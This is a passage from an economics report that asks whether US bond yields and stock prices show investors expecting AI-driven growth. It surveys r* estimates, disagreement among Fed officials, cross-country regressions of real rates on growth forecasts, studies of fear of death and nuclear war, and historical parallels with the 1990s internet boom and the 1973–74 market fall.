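| 30-year yield | 1.42% | 3.19% | 0.4%, then 2.2% | 0.2%, then 1.1% |
| Forward rate, years 11–30 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 0.5%, then 2.4% | 0.2%, then 1.2% |

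For comparison, the 20-year U.S. Treasury yield averaged 2.92% in September 2026, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) from ALFRED, FRED's archive.

The January 2023 results are implausible as forecasts, because few people then expected consumption to grow by only 0.3% a year for a decade. The formula must be wrong somewhere, perhaps in the value of ρ or in making no allowance for precautionary saving. Such an error matters less for the change between the two dates. Taken at face value, the change means investors raised their forecasts of long-run annual growth by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Even the highest figure in the table, 2.4%, is ordinary growth for a rich country.

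The result is different if investors see transformative AI as an all-or-nothing event. Suppose they gave it no chance in January 2023 and believe it would make their bonds worthless. If belief in AI caused the entire rise in yields since then, they would now give it a 14% chance within ten years and a 41% chance within thirty. Attributing the entire rise to AI is an extreme assumption, though, because a large part of it is recent and came as the Fed was tightening policy. The ten-year yield averaged 2.18% in June 2026 and 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

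### Why r* has risen since 2020

Estimates of r\* should be less sensitive to a few months of Fed policy, and they have risen too. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a survey of professional forecasters whose estimates of r\* fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and have recovered about one point since 2020. Fed policymakers have also raised their estimates. A statistical model by Del Negro and colleagues, which combines bond returns, inflation and surveys, shows an increase of slightly more than one point. With θ = 1, a one-point rise could mean that investors expect growth to be one point faster, but economists have several other explanations.

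Government borrowing raises interest rates because it competes with companies and households for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch cite Laubach (2009), who found that an increase in the projected deficit of 1% of GDP raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 percentage points. By that estimate, projected deficits would have had to grow by 4% of GDP to raise rates by one percentage point. US debt forecasts have worsened, and Fed governor Christopher Waller warned in 2024 that deficits would push r\* up. But Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, argued in 2025 that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing it strongly down.

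Another possible explanation is a fall in global saving. Ageing populations and cautious savers in emerging economies helped to lower r\* for decades, so less saving would raise it again. But Christensen and Rudebusch note that demographic change still seems to be holding real rates down, which makes this a doubtful explanation for a sudden reversal.

AI could raise r\* in two ways. People who expect higher incomes save less, as in the growth formula. Companies also borrow to pay for data centers and other equipment, which pushes up interest rates whether or not the investment pays off. Heavy AI investment is therefore weaker evidence of future growth than a fall in saving would be, because it shows only that some companies and their lenders expect to profit.

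The timing of the rise is hard to reconcile with either version. Most of the rise in the four estimates came between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT, which first brought generative AI to wide public attention, was not released until 30 November 2022. By then the ten-year TIPS yield had climbed from an average of −0.99% in December 2021 to 1.52% in November 2022. AI is very unlikely to have caused that increase, though it may have contributed to the later one. Richter attributes the low starting point for long-term TIPS yields to the Fed's heavy purchases, which it wound down in early 2022.

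Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r\* a puzzle. They find that yield changes around federal budget news account for only about a fifth of the rise, and that yield changes around AI news go in the opposite direction.

### The dispute among US central bankers

Fed officials disagree about what AI means for interest rates. In a February 2026 speech, governor Michael Barr said the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting them. He argued that companies would invest more and that households, expecting higher lifetime earnings, would save less. Both changes would raise r\*, which central bankers usually call the neutral rate. Christensen and Rudebusch quote him as saying that he had already raised his own estimate of it modestly the year before because of higher productivity.

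Several colleagues took a similar view. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that lasting productivity gains would probably raise the neutral rate "at least temporarily" (Newsmax, *Warsh Bets on AI Boom to Justify Fed Rate Cuts*, 2026). Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, also thought AI might raise it (Mena and Towfighi, *Trump's Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*, 2026). Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed made the same argument from what she called the standard model, but said there was little sign so far that AI was fundamentally changing the US economy (World Journal, *Fed官員暗示：AI恐帶來升息壓力*, in Chinese).

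Kevin Warsh, who has since become Fed chair, argued for lower rates. He called AI "structurally disinflationary", meaning that it would hold inflation down by continuing to lower costs. In his view, the Fed could then keep rates low without overheating the economy, as he believes it did under Alan Greenspan during the internet boom. Miran made a similar case in 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret Warsh and Miran's view as implying a lower r\*.

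The two sides are partly answering different questions. If AI lets companies produce more before customers start to spend more, inflation falls and the Fed can hold its policy rate below the neutral rate for a while, even if the neutral rate has risen. If companies and households spend before the gains arrive, inflation rises first and the Fed has to tighten. Warsh could therefore be right about the next few years while Barr is right about the 2030s. Barr's argument matters more for long-term yields, and it is the one consistent with the growth formula.

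So far, spending seems to have come first. The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, to 3.75–4%. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Sees Further Policy Adjustments As Inflation Risks Rise* reports that Barr supported the increase a week later and said more would probably follow. He blamed price pressures on tariffs, wars and the surge in AI investment. Rugaber's *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) reports that by November many officials partly blamed the AI buildout for inflation, because it had raised demand for chips, electricity and copper.

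At a Fed conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Warsh said that growth could remain "substantially higher than the long-run average" if AI sped up the production of ideas. He did not mention inflation or the Fed's next decision. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* quotes him as expecting "important implications for monetary policy down the road", without saying in which direction. The growth formula predicts higher real interest rates in his best case, where growth stays above its long-run average and workers share in the gains.

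## Testing whether real interest rates follow expected growth

Fed officials who think AI will push interest rates up rely on the growth formula, in which real rates rise when people expect to be richer. Economists have tested this link using a few decades of forecasts and several centuries of interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that it holds in recent data, while earlier researchers mostly found a weak or even negative link.

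### Growth forecasts and real rates since the 1990s

To test the formula, an economist needs a long-term real interest rate and a forecast of growth over the same years. Chow and colleagues took their forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly asks professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Its surveys cover 89 countries. For 14 countries, including the US and Britain, the researchers read real rates directly from inflation-linked government bonds. For the larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond.

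Some of these governments might not repay their debts, and lenders charge extra for that risk. To remove this extra charge from yields, Chow and colleagues used the prices of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default. They assumed that bondholders would recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 1% a year, this implies a 22% chance of default over ten years, or about 2.5% a year. They subtracted this annual probability from the yield, which probably removes too much, because a bondholder with a 2.5% chance each year of losing 40% needs only one extra percentage point of yield. When they subtracted the price of the insurance instead, the link between growth and real rates was still positive and statistically significant.

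The table gives the results from their November 2023 draft. Each figure is how many percentage points higher the real rate was when forecast growth was one point higher. This number is θ in the growth formula.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
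| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All 16 estimates are positive, and 15 are significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because comparing changes cancels any measurement error that stays constant within a country. The 12 estimates based on changes average 0.53.

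Growth forecasts explain little of the variation in real rates. They account for 21–27% of the differences in the level of real rates when these are measured with inflation-linked bonds, but only 1% when measured with ordinary bonds. Changes in the forecasts explain 1–10% of the changes in real rates, and the share is highest for five-year changes in expected consumption growth. Chow and colleagues find that last result encouraging because five-year changes should contain the least short-term noise, but they accept that much else affects real rates.

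The estimates could be too low or too high. Surveys only roughly capture what bond buyers expect, and random errors in the forecasts make the link look weaker than it is. But a recession can lead forecasters to expect less growth and central banks to cut interest rates, so expected growth and rates would fall together even if nobody changed their saving because of the forecast. Countries' bond yields also tend to move together, so hundreds of observations contain much less information than the same number of independent ones would.

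Chow and colleagues also left out the most volatile periods, when their adjustment for default risk works badly. They dropped every case in which forecast growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys or the real rate changed by more than three points. With those cases included, the estimates keep their signs and mostly stay significant. But large changes in growth forecasts are rare and would be especially useful for judging how bond markets might react to transformative AI.

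Chow and colleagues also compared real yields in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. This is weak evidence because the periods overlap, leaving only about ten separate decades across the four countries, and because their economies rise and fall together. Chow and colleagues used the pattern to forecast annual growth of 2.6% from the US real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the British yield of −0.2%, while warning that this took the data "far too seriously". The same pattern would imply growth of nearly 4% a year from the ten-year TIPS yield of 2.78% in November 2026, compared with 1.8% from the growth formula with θ = 1.

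Chow and colleagues planned to use news about patents to test whether growth expectations cause real rates to rise. An important new patent could raise growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to interest rates, so a rise in real rates afterwards would be better evidence of causation than a correlation. In the 2023 draft, they wrote that patent announcements increase both future growth and real interest rates, but they gave no estimates and marked the section "In progress". According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version shows that medium-term real rates are positively correlated across countries with both expected and realized growth.

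### Why earlier studies found a weaker link

In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015), Hamilton, Harris and colleagues used data from several countries going back to the 19th century and concluded that the link between the equilibrium interest rate and trend growth was "much more tenuous than widely believed". A blog post about the paper, *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), compares growth with real rates over seven US expansions up to 2007. Growth was generally slower when real rates were higher, but excluding the brief expansion that ended in 1981, when the Fed was raising rates to fight high inflation, makes the correlation modestly positive.

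Andrews and Farboodi list four other studies that found a modest or negative relationship: Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024). They note that these studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

The length of the loan matters because high short-term rates slow the economy for a year or two, whereas in the growth formula higher expected growth raises rates. Hamilton and colleagues studied the federal funds rate, which the Fed controls and banks charge each other for overnight loans. Its link with growth therefore partly reflects the effect of monetary policy.

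Borio and colleagues estimated expected inflation from past inflation, as did Lunsford and West. This method can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, but professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. A bond yielding 5% would have a real yield of 1.3% using past inflation and 2.3% using the forecast. But even when Chow and colleagues used forecasters' own expectations for ordinary bonds, growth still explained only 1% of the differences in real rates.

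Default risk is a bigger problem in very old data. Schmelzing (2019) collected interest rates from 1311 to 2018 and found that real rates had declined steadily, but they rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders feared that governments would not repay them. Chow and colleagues suspect that rates fell over the long run partly because borrowers became safer. People may also have become more patient, which would lower ρ in the growth formula.

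That long decline in real rates spanned the industrial revolution, when growth rose about tenfold, but it doesn't refute the formula, because growth started from almost nothing. If growth rose from 0.1% to 1% a year, the formula with θ = 1 predicts that real rates would rise by only 0.9 percentage points over several generations. A gradual fall in default risk could easily have hidden that rise. Also, few lenders in 1780 can have foreseen that growth would accelerate.

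### Inflation memories and other long-run influences

Besides measurement problems, monetary policy may help explain the weak link between real interest rates and expected growth. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, attributes a large share of the long swings in real rates to monetary policy. People base their long-run inflation expectations largely on the inflation they have lived through. Someone who remembers years of 8% inflation may still expect 4% after the central bank announces a 2% target. To change such expectations, the central bank has to keep inflation low for years, which means keeping real rates high. Nagel found a strong positive relationship between these experience-based expectations and real rates in the US, Germany, Britain and Japan.

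According to Nagel, investors do not foresee that short-term rates will eventually come back down, so long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones. This undermines the case for using long bonds to forecast growth, which assumes that the central bank's influence fades within a few years. His account also complicates Chow and colleagues' regressions. Real rates could have fallen as memories of high inflation faded, and if growth forecasts were drifting down in the same decades, the regressions would overstate the effect of expected growth. The inflation surge of 2021–2022 may also have left new memories, which could explain part of the later rise in real yields.

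Hillenbrand (2025) found that essentially all of the decline in long-term US rates before the pandemic took place within three-day windows around Fed meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch report this result and found the same for their own four estimates of r\*. The pattern also points to monetary policy, although the Fed need not have caused the decline. Investors may have used its meetings to rethink the economy's long-run prospects, including growth. Since 2020, none of the rise in long-term yields or r\* has taken place within these windows.

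Other researchers explain the decline through saving and investment. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that r\* in advanced economies fell by about five percentage points over half a century, and attributes this to changes in the demand for capital and especially in its supply. Slower productivity growth, slower population growth and longer retirements all contributed. With θ = 1, a one-point slowdown in growth would explain only one of the five points.

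Factors other than growth have evidently moved real rates by several points over a few decades. A 50% chance of transformative AI within thirty years would add only about 2.3 points to the 30-year yield, so an increase of that size could easily go unnoticed in the historical data.

### Fear of death and saving

The evidence that fear of extinction raises real rates is indirect, and most of it comes from studies of how individuals respond to their own life expectancy.

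In Malawi, Baranov and Kohler (2018) compared places that gained access to a new AIDS treatment at different times, and found that people saved more after it arrived. The treatment may also have made people healthier and better able to earn, so longer lives might not fully explain the increase in saving. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) largely avoided this problem with an experiment, also in Malawi, that gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock. In the US, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after allowing for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

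Other researchers looked at schooling. In the Huntington's disease study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), people who learned early that they carried the gene were much less likely to finish college. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell steeply between 1946 and 1953, and found that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

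Schooling decisions are an imperfect guide to how the fear of death affects bond buying, because people who expect to die young can leave their children bonds but not a degree. Fear of extinction could reduce saving more than fear of one's own death does, because extinction would leave no heirs. But the people in these studies had concrete news about their own health, whereas bond buyers would have to act on a small and disputed probability of extinction.

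The fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel, because nuclear war threatens heirs as well. Russett and Slemrod (1993) used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and linked diminished expectations of nuclear war to increased personal savings. Slemrod (1990) compared 19 OECD countries in the 1980s and found some evidence that countries where more people feared nuclear war saved less. Slemrod (1982) and Russett, Cowden and colleagues (1994) also compared the US saving rate during the Cold War with opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe.

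Chow and colleagues' draft reverses the American results by linking greater fear to higher saving. This looks like a slip, because they cite the studies in support of their theory, which predicts lower saving, and the title of the 1993 paper contradicts their description.

Even with the sign corrected, these are only correlations, and the 19 countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would badly need savings. People might save less because they expect a war to destroy their property, rather than because they expect everyone to die. In that case, a fall in saving would be weak evidence about the yield investors would demand on a safe bond.

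Burdekin and Siklos (2022) studied American, Canadian and Mexican share prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and concluded that investors thought nuclear war very unlikely. Finer (2021) found that US companies whose headquarters were more exposed to missiles in Cuba lost more of their value. Investors apparently took the danger of local destruction into account, but a comparison between companies cannot detect fear of extinction, because extinction would ruin every company.

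### Extrapolating to growth of 30%

Economists have estimated the link between growth and real interest rates in economies that mostly grow by a few percent a year, but transformative AI would mean growth of 30% a year. China, which grew by around 10% a year for three decades, is among the closest modern examples. However, its government controlled interest rates and restricted capital flows.

If the estimates in the table also hold at much higher growth rates, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by 5 to 28 percentage points, or by 15 points using the average estimate. Even the smallest of these increases would be easy to notice, so the uncertainty about θ gives little support to the view that investors are sure of explosive growth.

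Smaller accelerations are much harder to detect. By the average estimate, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% would raise real rates by 1.6 percentage points. The ten-year TIPS yield rose by almost as much between January 2023 and November 2026, when many other things were also changing. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said growth of 10% or more would certainly push interest rates up a lot, but detecting 5% growth from them "would be hard". He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic. In his view, the bond market mainly rules out explosive growth in the near future.

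The link between real interest rates and expected growth might also change if AI distributed income very differently than past growth did. In Maresca's model, bondholders miss out on the boom and yields fall slightly at every maturity. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. These results depend on AI automating most human labor. No country in Chow and colleagues' data has been through such a change, so a positive link in the past does not rule out a negative one during an AI boom.

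## Checking whether bond yields anticipated the computer and internet boom

US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew faster from the mid-1990s as companies adopted computers and then the internet. Annual growth rose by about 1.1 percentage points after 1995 and by another 0.7 points after 2000, then fell back in the mid-2000s. If bond investors had foreseen these changes, long-term real yields should have risen before productivity accelerated and fallen before it slowed.

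### Productivity, forecasts and yields from 1995 to 2006

Statisticians revise productivity figures for years, so an investor in 1997 saw different numbers from those in later databases. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the figures available each January. The table compares them with the same years' figures as they stood in 2004. It also shows the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks each February about average productivity growth over the next ten years.

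The table gives two measures of real yields. The first is the average January yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds minus forecasters' expected inflation, which was about 3.5% in 1995, 3% in 1996 and 1997, and 2.5% after that. The second is the coupon rate on the ten-year TIPS issued that January, which the Treasury sets at most an eighth of a percentage point below the auction yield.

| January | Previous year's productivity growth, as first published | Same year, as revised by 2004 | Ten-year productivity forecast | Real yield, ordinary bonds | TIPS coupon |
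|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.50% | 4.3% | – |
| 1996 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.50% | 2.7% | – |
| 1997 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.27% | 3.6% | 3.38% |
| 1998 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.50% | 3.0% | 3.63% |
| 1999 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.55% | 2.2% | 3.88% |
| 2000 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.40% | 4.2% | 4.25% |
| 2001 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.50% | 2.7% | 3.50% |
| 2002 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.10% | 2.5% | 3.38% |
| 2004 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.50% | 1.7% | 2.00% |
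| 2006 | – | – | 2.44% | 1.9% | 2.00% |

Real yields were about as high in January 1995 as at the height of the internet boom. Forecasters had expected productivity growth of 1.5% in every survey since 1992, so optimism about technology can hardly explain the high yields in January 1995. The Fed had raised its policy rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and February 1995. Over the rest of 1995, just before productivity accelerated, the real yield on ordinary bonds fell by about 1.6 percentage points.

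### Why forecasters took years to notice

In January 1997, the published figures showed that productivity grew only 0.7% in 1996. Statisticians later raised this to 2.5%, but at the time growth appeared to have slowed. The economist Alan Blinder estimated the long-run trend at 1.1% that year. Another economist, Robert Gordon, estimated it at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

The median forecast rose by only 0.05 percentage points between the 1995 and 1999 surveys, then by 0.85 points in a single year. Part of that jump came from a late-1999 change in how US statisticians measured GDP, which forecasters said raised their estimates of long-run growth by about 0.2 points on average. The White House acknowledged the acceleration in early 2000, when its *Economic Report of the President* counted 1999 as the fourth straight year of strong productivity growth.

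Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces most of this pattern:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If a forecaster believes the trend is 1.5% and productivity grows by 2.5%, the forecaster raises the estimate to about 1.6%. The adjustment is small because productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in the 1990s. A forecaster following this rule takes almost six years to recognize half of a permanent change. The rule's estimates closely match the surveys, including their dip in 1997, when they are calculated from the figures available at the time. With the revised figures, the estimates rise fairly steadily from 1996 instead, so forecasters were slow partly because the early data were wrong.

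Forecasters had also been slow to recognize bad news. In 1970, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers expected trend productivity growth of 2.8%. It did not cut its estimate to 1.5% until 1979, although productivity growth had slowed early in the decade.

Edge and colleagues studied how slow learning affects bond yields by putting the learning rule into a standard growth model with θ = 1, then raising productivity growth permanently. If people recognize the change immediately, real long-term yields rise significantly within a few years. Investment and employment fall sharply, because people who know they will be richer consume more now. If people learn gradually, investment booms and yields rise slowly over about a decade. The late 1990s looked much more like the gradual-learning case.

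Traders might have known more than economists, since companies can see how new computers affect their own costs before the effects show up in national statistics. Edge and colleagues reply that each person's future wages and investment returns depend on those of the whole economy, so everyone has to solve the same forecasting problem. That is a reasonable defense, but some traders could still have solved it sooner.

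### Whether yields led the data

TIPS seem to offer some evidence that investors anticipated the boom. Their coupon rate rose by half a percentage point between January 1997 and January 1999, before forecasters made their large upward revision. But the real yield on ordinary bonds fell by about 1.4 points over the same two years.

TIPS yields most likely rose early on because few investors wanted TIPS, which the Treasury had been selling for only two years. After Russia defaulted in August 1998 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, investors rushed into ordinary Treasury bonds, which were much easier to sell. In January 1999 the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields implied inflation of only about 0.8% a year, while forecasters expected 2.5%. So much of the early rise was probably a growing liquidity premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding bonds that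 are harder to sell.

By January 2000, both measures of the real yield were a little over 4%. The yield on ordinary bonds had risen by two percentage points in the same year that forecasters raised their productivity forecasts. Both increases came about four years after productivity had accelerated.

Yields peaked around the start of 2000. Over the next year, the TIPS coupon fell by 0.75 percentage points and the real yield on ordinary bonds by 1.5 points, even though forecasters became slightly more optimistic and the first figures for 2000 showed productivity growth of 4.4%. By January 2004, productivity had grown by more than 4% for two years running, and forecasters expected it to grow by 2.5% a year for the next decade, slightly more than they had expected in 2000. Yet the TIPS coupon was less than half its 2000 level.

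Productivity growth then slowed around 2005. The earlier fall in yields probably did not reflect expectations of this slowdown, because yields fell while productivity was growing fastest and rose as its growth slowed. The ten-year TIPS issued in January 2005 carried a coupon of 1.63%, and those issued two years later carried 2.38%.

Officials and forecasters expected productivity growth to slow from its unusually fast pace. Early in 2005, the White House's *Analytical Perspectives* noted that most other forecasters also expected this, but it predicted that growth would still be strong over the next decade. Over the following year, forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006) lowered their ten-year productivity growth forecast by just 0.06 percentage points, from 2.50% to 2.44%.

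In mid-2005 Fox News reported that ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 3.92% and that forecasters expected inflation of 2.5% and GDP growth of 3.2% a year over the next decade. This implies a real yield of only 1.4%. Long-term yields had fallen even though the Fed had raised its policy rate by two percentage points since June 2004, which its chair, Alan Greenspan, called a "conundrum". Christensen and Rudebusch attribute the long decline in r\*, the equilibrium real interest rate, partly to cheaper capital goods, along with population ageing and saving in emerging economies.

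Growth forecasts remained fairly steady through the financial crisis. In June 2010, respondents to the Livingston Survey, another poll of forecasters, expected GDP to grow 2.8% a year over ten years, according to ForexLive's *Unemployment rate Still Expected Above 9% Into Mid 2011* (2010). The ten-year TIPS issued that January had a coupon of 1.38%, almost three percentage points below the rate in 2000.

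Real yields at the peak were also a poor forecast of later growth. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, a real yield of 4.25% implies that consumption per person will grow by about 3.3% a year. US GDP grew by slightly less than 2% a year over the next decade, and GDP per person grew even more slowly. Part of that shortfall came from the financial crisis, which investors in 2000 could hardly have predicted.

### Other causes of high real yields around 2000

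The Fed was raising its policy rate as yields peaked. The Cleveland Fed (2000) reported that since late December traders had consistently priced in a quarter-point increase for February and at least one more by June. If investors expected the policy rate to be one percentage point higher for three years, that expectation would have added about 0.3 points to the ten-year yield. The rest of the rise needs another explanation, unless investors expected the Fed to keep rates high for much longer.

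Companies' heavy borrowing to buy computers, software and telecommunications equipment also pushed yields up, whether or not the equipment paid off. It is impossible to distinguish the effect of this borrowing from that of households expecting higher incomes using yields alone, because optimism about technology encouraged both. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index also peaked in early 2000, and the crash that followed reduced both investment and expected incomes.

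Falling government borrowing pushed yields down over the same period. The federal budget went from a deficit of 0.3% of GDP in 1997 to a surplus of 2.3% in 2000. Laubach estimates that long-term real yields fall by 0.25 percentage points for each 1% of GDP reduction in projected deficits. If projected budgets improved as much as actual ones did, this implies that the improvement lowered yields by roughly 0.65 points. The technology boom could therefore have added more to yields than their net rise suggests. However, the boom also helped create the surplus by raising tax revenue, so it caused some of the offset.

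### How the central bank's response changes the signal

Good news about future productivity may show up mainly as a fall in short-term yields. In *News Shocks and the Slope of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, Kurmann and Otrok (2013) used a statistical model to find the single kind of shock that best explained unpredictable changes in the slope of the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term yields. This shock accounted for most of these changes, and its effects on the economy closely resembled those of news about future productivity.

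In their account, the yield curve steepens after good news because short-term yields fall sharply while long-term yields move much less. If people expect companies to produce more cheaply in future, inflation tends to fall now, and the Fed responds by cutting its policy rate. The cut can hide the effect of higher expected growth on a ten-year yield, because that yield averages the lower short-term rates of the next few years with the higher ones that may follow. If the Fed kept its rate unchanged or raised it because of strong demand, the same news could push up yields at every maturity.

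Other economists have questioned the evidence for this pattern because it relies on estimates of total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labor and capital don't explain. Economists also have to adjust these estimates for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, which nobody observes directly. Kurmann and Sims (2019), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, show how much this adjustment matters by comparing the 2007 and 2014 versions of the standard US series. Over the same 60 years, the two versions' quarterly growth rates had a correlation of only 0.56.

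Using updated productivity data, Cascaldi-Garcia (2017) found a much weaker link between productivity news and the slope of the yield curve. Kurmann and Otrok (2017) replied that his calculation had mixed up good and bad news. By slightly changing how the program labeled each shock, they largely recovered their original results.

Kurmann and Sims used a method that depends less on short-term productivity data. They looked for the shock that best explained productivity many years later, and found that inflation and asset prices reacted immediately and sharply, while productivity did not change significantly for several quarters. This suggests that markets contain some early information about productivity. But they identified the shock using decades of later data, so an investor at the time might not have been able to recognize it as productivity news.

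The late 1990s fit the pattern poorly. The Fed raised its policy rate from June 1999 to May 2000, and by December 2000 the ten-year Treasury yield was more than a percentage point below the overnight rate. An observer looking only at the slope of the yield curve would have inferred bad news about productivity, even as forecasters were becoming more optimistic.

### Real rates in the early 1980s

Personal computers were spreading in the early 1980s, and real yields were even higher than in 2000. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded about 12.5% on average in 1984, while forecasters expected long-run inflation of around 6%. The resulting real yield of about 6.5% would imply growth of 5.5% a year if ρ = 1% and θ = 1. But according to Edge and colleagues' data, the Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow by 1.8% a year.

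Even perfect foresight about computers would not explain bond yields in 1984. A ten-year bond bought that year matured in 1994, before productivity accelerated. Thirty-year Treasury bonds matured after the boom, so their yields could have reflected it, but those yields were about the same as ten-year yields.

Monetary policy is a much better explanation. Under Paul Volcker, the Fed had raised interest rates to end the inflation of the 1970s, and many investors doubted that the fall in inflation would last. If bond buyers expected 8% inflation when surveyed forecasters expected 6%, the real yield was two percentage points lower than the survey-based estimate. Christensen and Rudebusch conclude that falling inflation expectations were the main reason interest rates declined in the 1980s and 1990s.

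### How much the boom added to yields

Between January 1997 and January 2000, real yields rose by about 0.9 percentage points measured with TIPS and 0.6 points measured with ordinary bonds. Subtracting 0.3 points for Fed policy and adding back 0.65 points for the improved budget leaves an increase of roughly 0.95 to 1.25 points. Without the deduction for Fed policy, the top of the range is about 1.55 points.

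Growth forecasts imply a similar or smaller rise in real yields. The median productivity forecast rose by 0.9 points between 1995 and 2000, which would raise real yields by 0.9 points if θ is 1. If θ is 0.53, the average estimate from Chow and colleagues' comparisons of changes in growth forecasts and real rates, yields would rise by about 0.5 points.

The computer and internet boom therefore probably added between 50 and 125 basis points to ten-year real yields at its peak, and at most about 150. The ten-year TIPS yield rose by 149 basis points between January 2023 and November 2026. Even if investors came to expect an AI boom as large as the internet boom during that time, that expectation would probably explain only part of the increase.

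## Checking whether stock prices anticipated earlier technology booms

Long-term real bond yields peaked about four years after US productivity accelerated in the 1990s. Technology shares had been rising fast since 1996, so they look like an earlier signal. But share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because the companies that will profit from a new technology may not be publicly traded when investors first learn of it. In that case, good news about the technology can make share prices fall.

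### The fall of 1973–74

The price of shares in the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell from 19.5 times annual earnings at the end of 1972 to 7.5 times two years later. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000) reports that the total value of US shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years. By 1996 it had reached 132%.

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) and *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) attribute this fall and recovery to the computer. Large companies are good at improving their existing methods, but their equipment, employees' training and managers' interests make it hard for them to adopt new ones. When investors learned what the microprocessor could do, they lowered their valuations of these companies. The companies that would later profit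 from it were still private or did not exist yet, so their gains could not appear in any share index.

Suppose all listed companies are together worth $100. An invention will shift $40 of that value to newcomers and create another $30 for them. Business as a whole is now worth $130, but the stock market falls to $60. The market rises to $130 only when the newcomers sell shares to the public.

Evidence on company age fits this account. Companies that were already on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in total share values between 1981 and 1996. Microsoft, for example, did not go public until 1986. Small companies' shares also outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four from 1974 to 1982. These facts show that newcomers succeeded, but they would look much the same if nobody had anticipated that success.

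Differences between industries are better evidence of foresight. In 1973–74, shares fell most in industries that used information technology intensively, and service companies did worse than many manufacturers. Jovanovic adds that households consumed more despite their losses on shares, as they would if they expected higher incomes.

The dates are a problem for this theory. Intel had developed its second microprocessor by late 1972, but affordable personal computers arrived over the next two years, when much of the fall in stock prices had already happened. Productivity did not accelerate until the mid-1990s, and even then forecasters took years to notice. Under this theory, investors in 1973 would have had to foresee the change two decades ahead.

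*Technological Change and the Stock Market* (Laitner and Stolyarov, 2003) offers an explanation that requires less foresight from investors. It studies Tobin's *q*, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment. This ratio is usually well above 1 because companies also own valuable knowledge, but it was below 1 from 1974 to 1984. In the paper's model, the microprocessor suddenly made much existing knowledge and equipment obsolete. Investors only had to notice that these assets had lost value for share prices to fall at once, while official statistics kept counting the old equipment as if it were still useful.

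### Oil and the productivity slowdown

The steep rise in oil prices in late 1973 is the obvious rival explanation for the fall in share values relative to output. Hobijn and Jovanovic reject it, arguing that an oil shock should hurt current earnings more than distant ones, and so raise share values relative to current output. Oil was also a small part of most companies' costs, and shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others.

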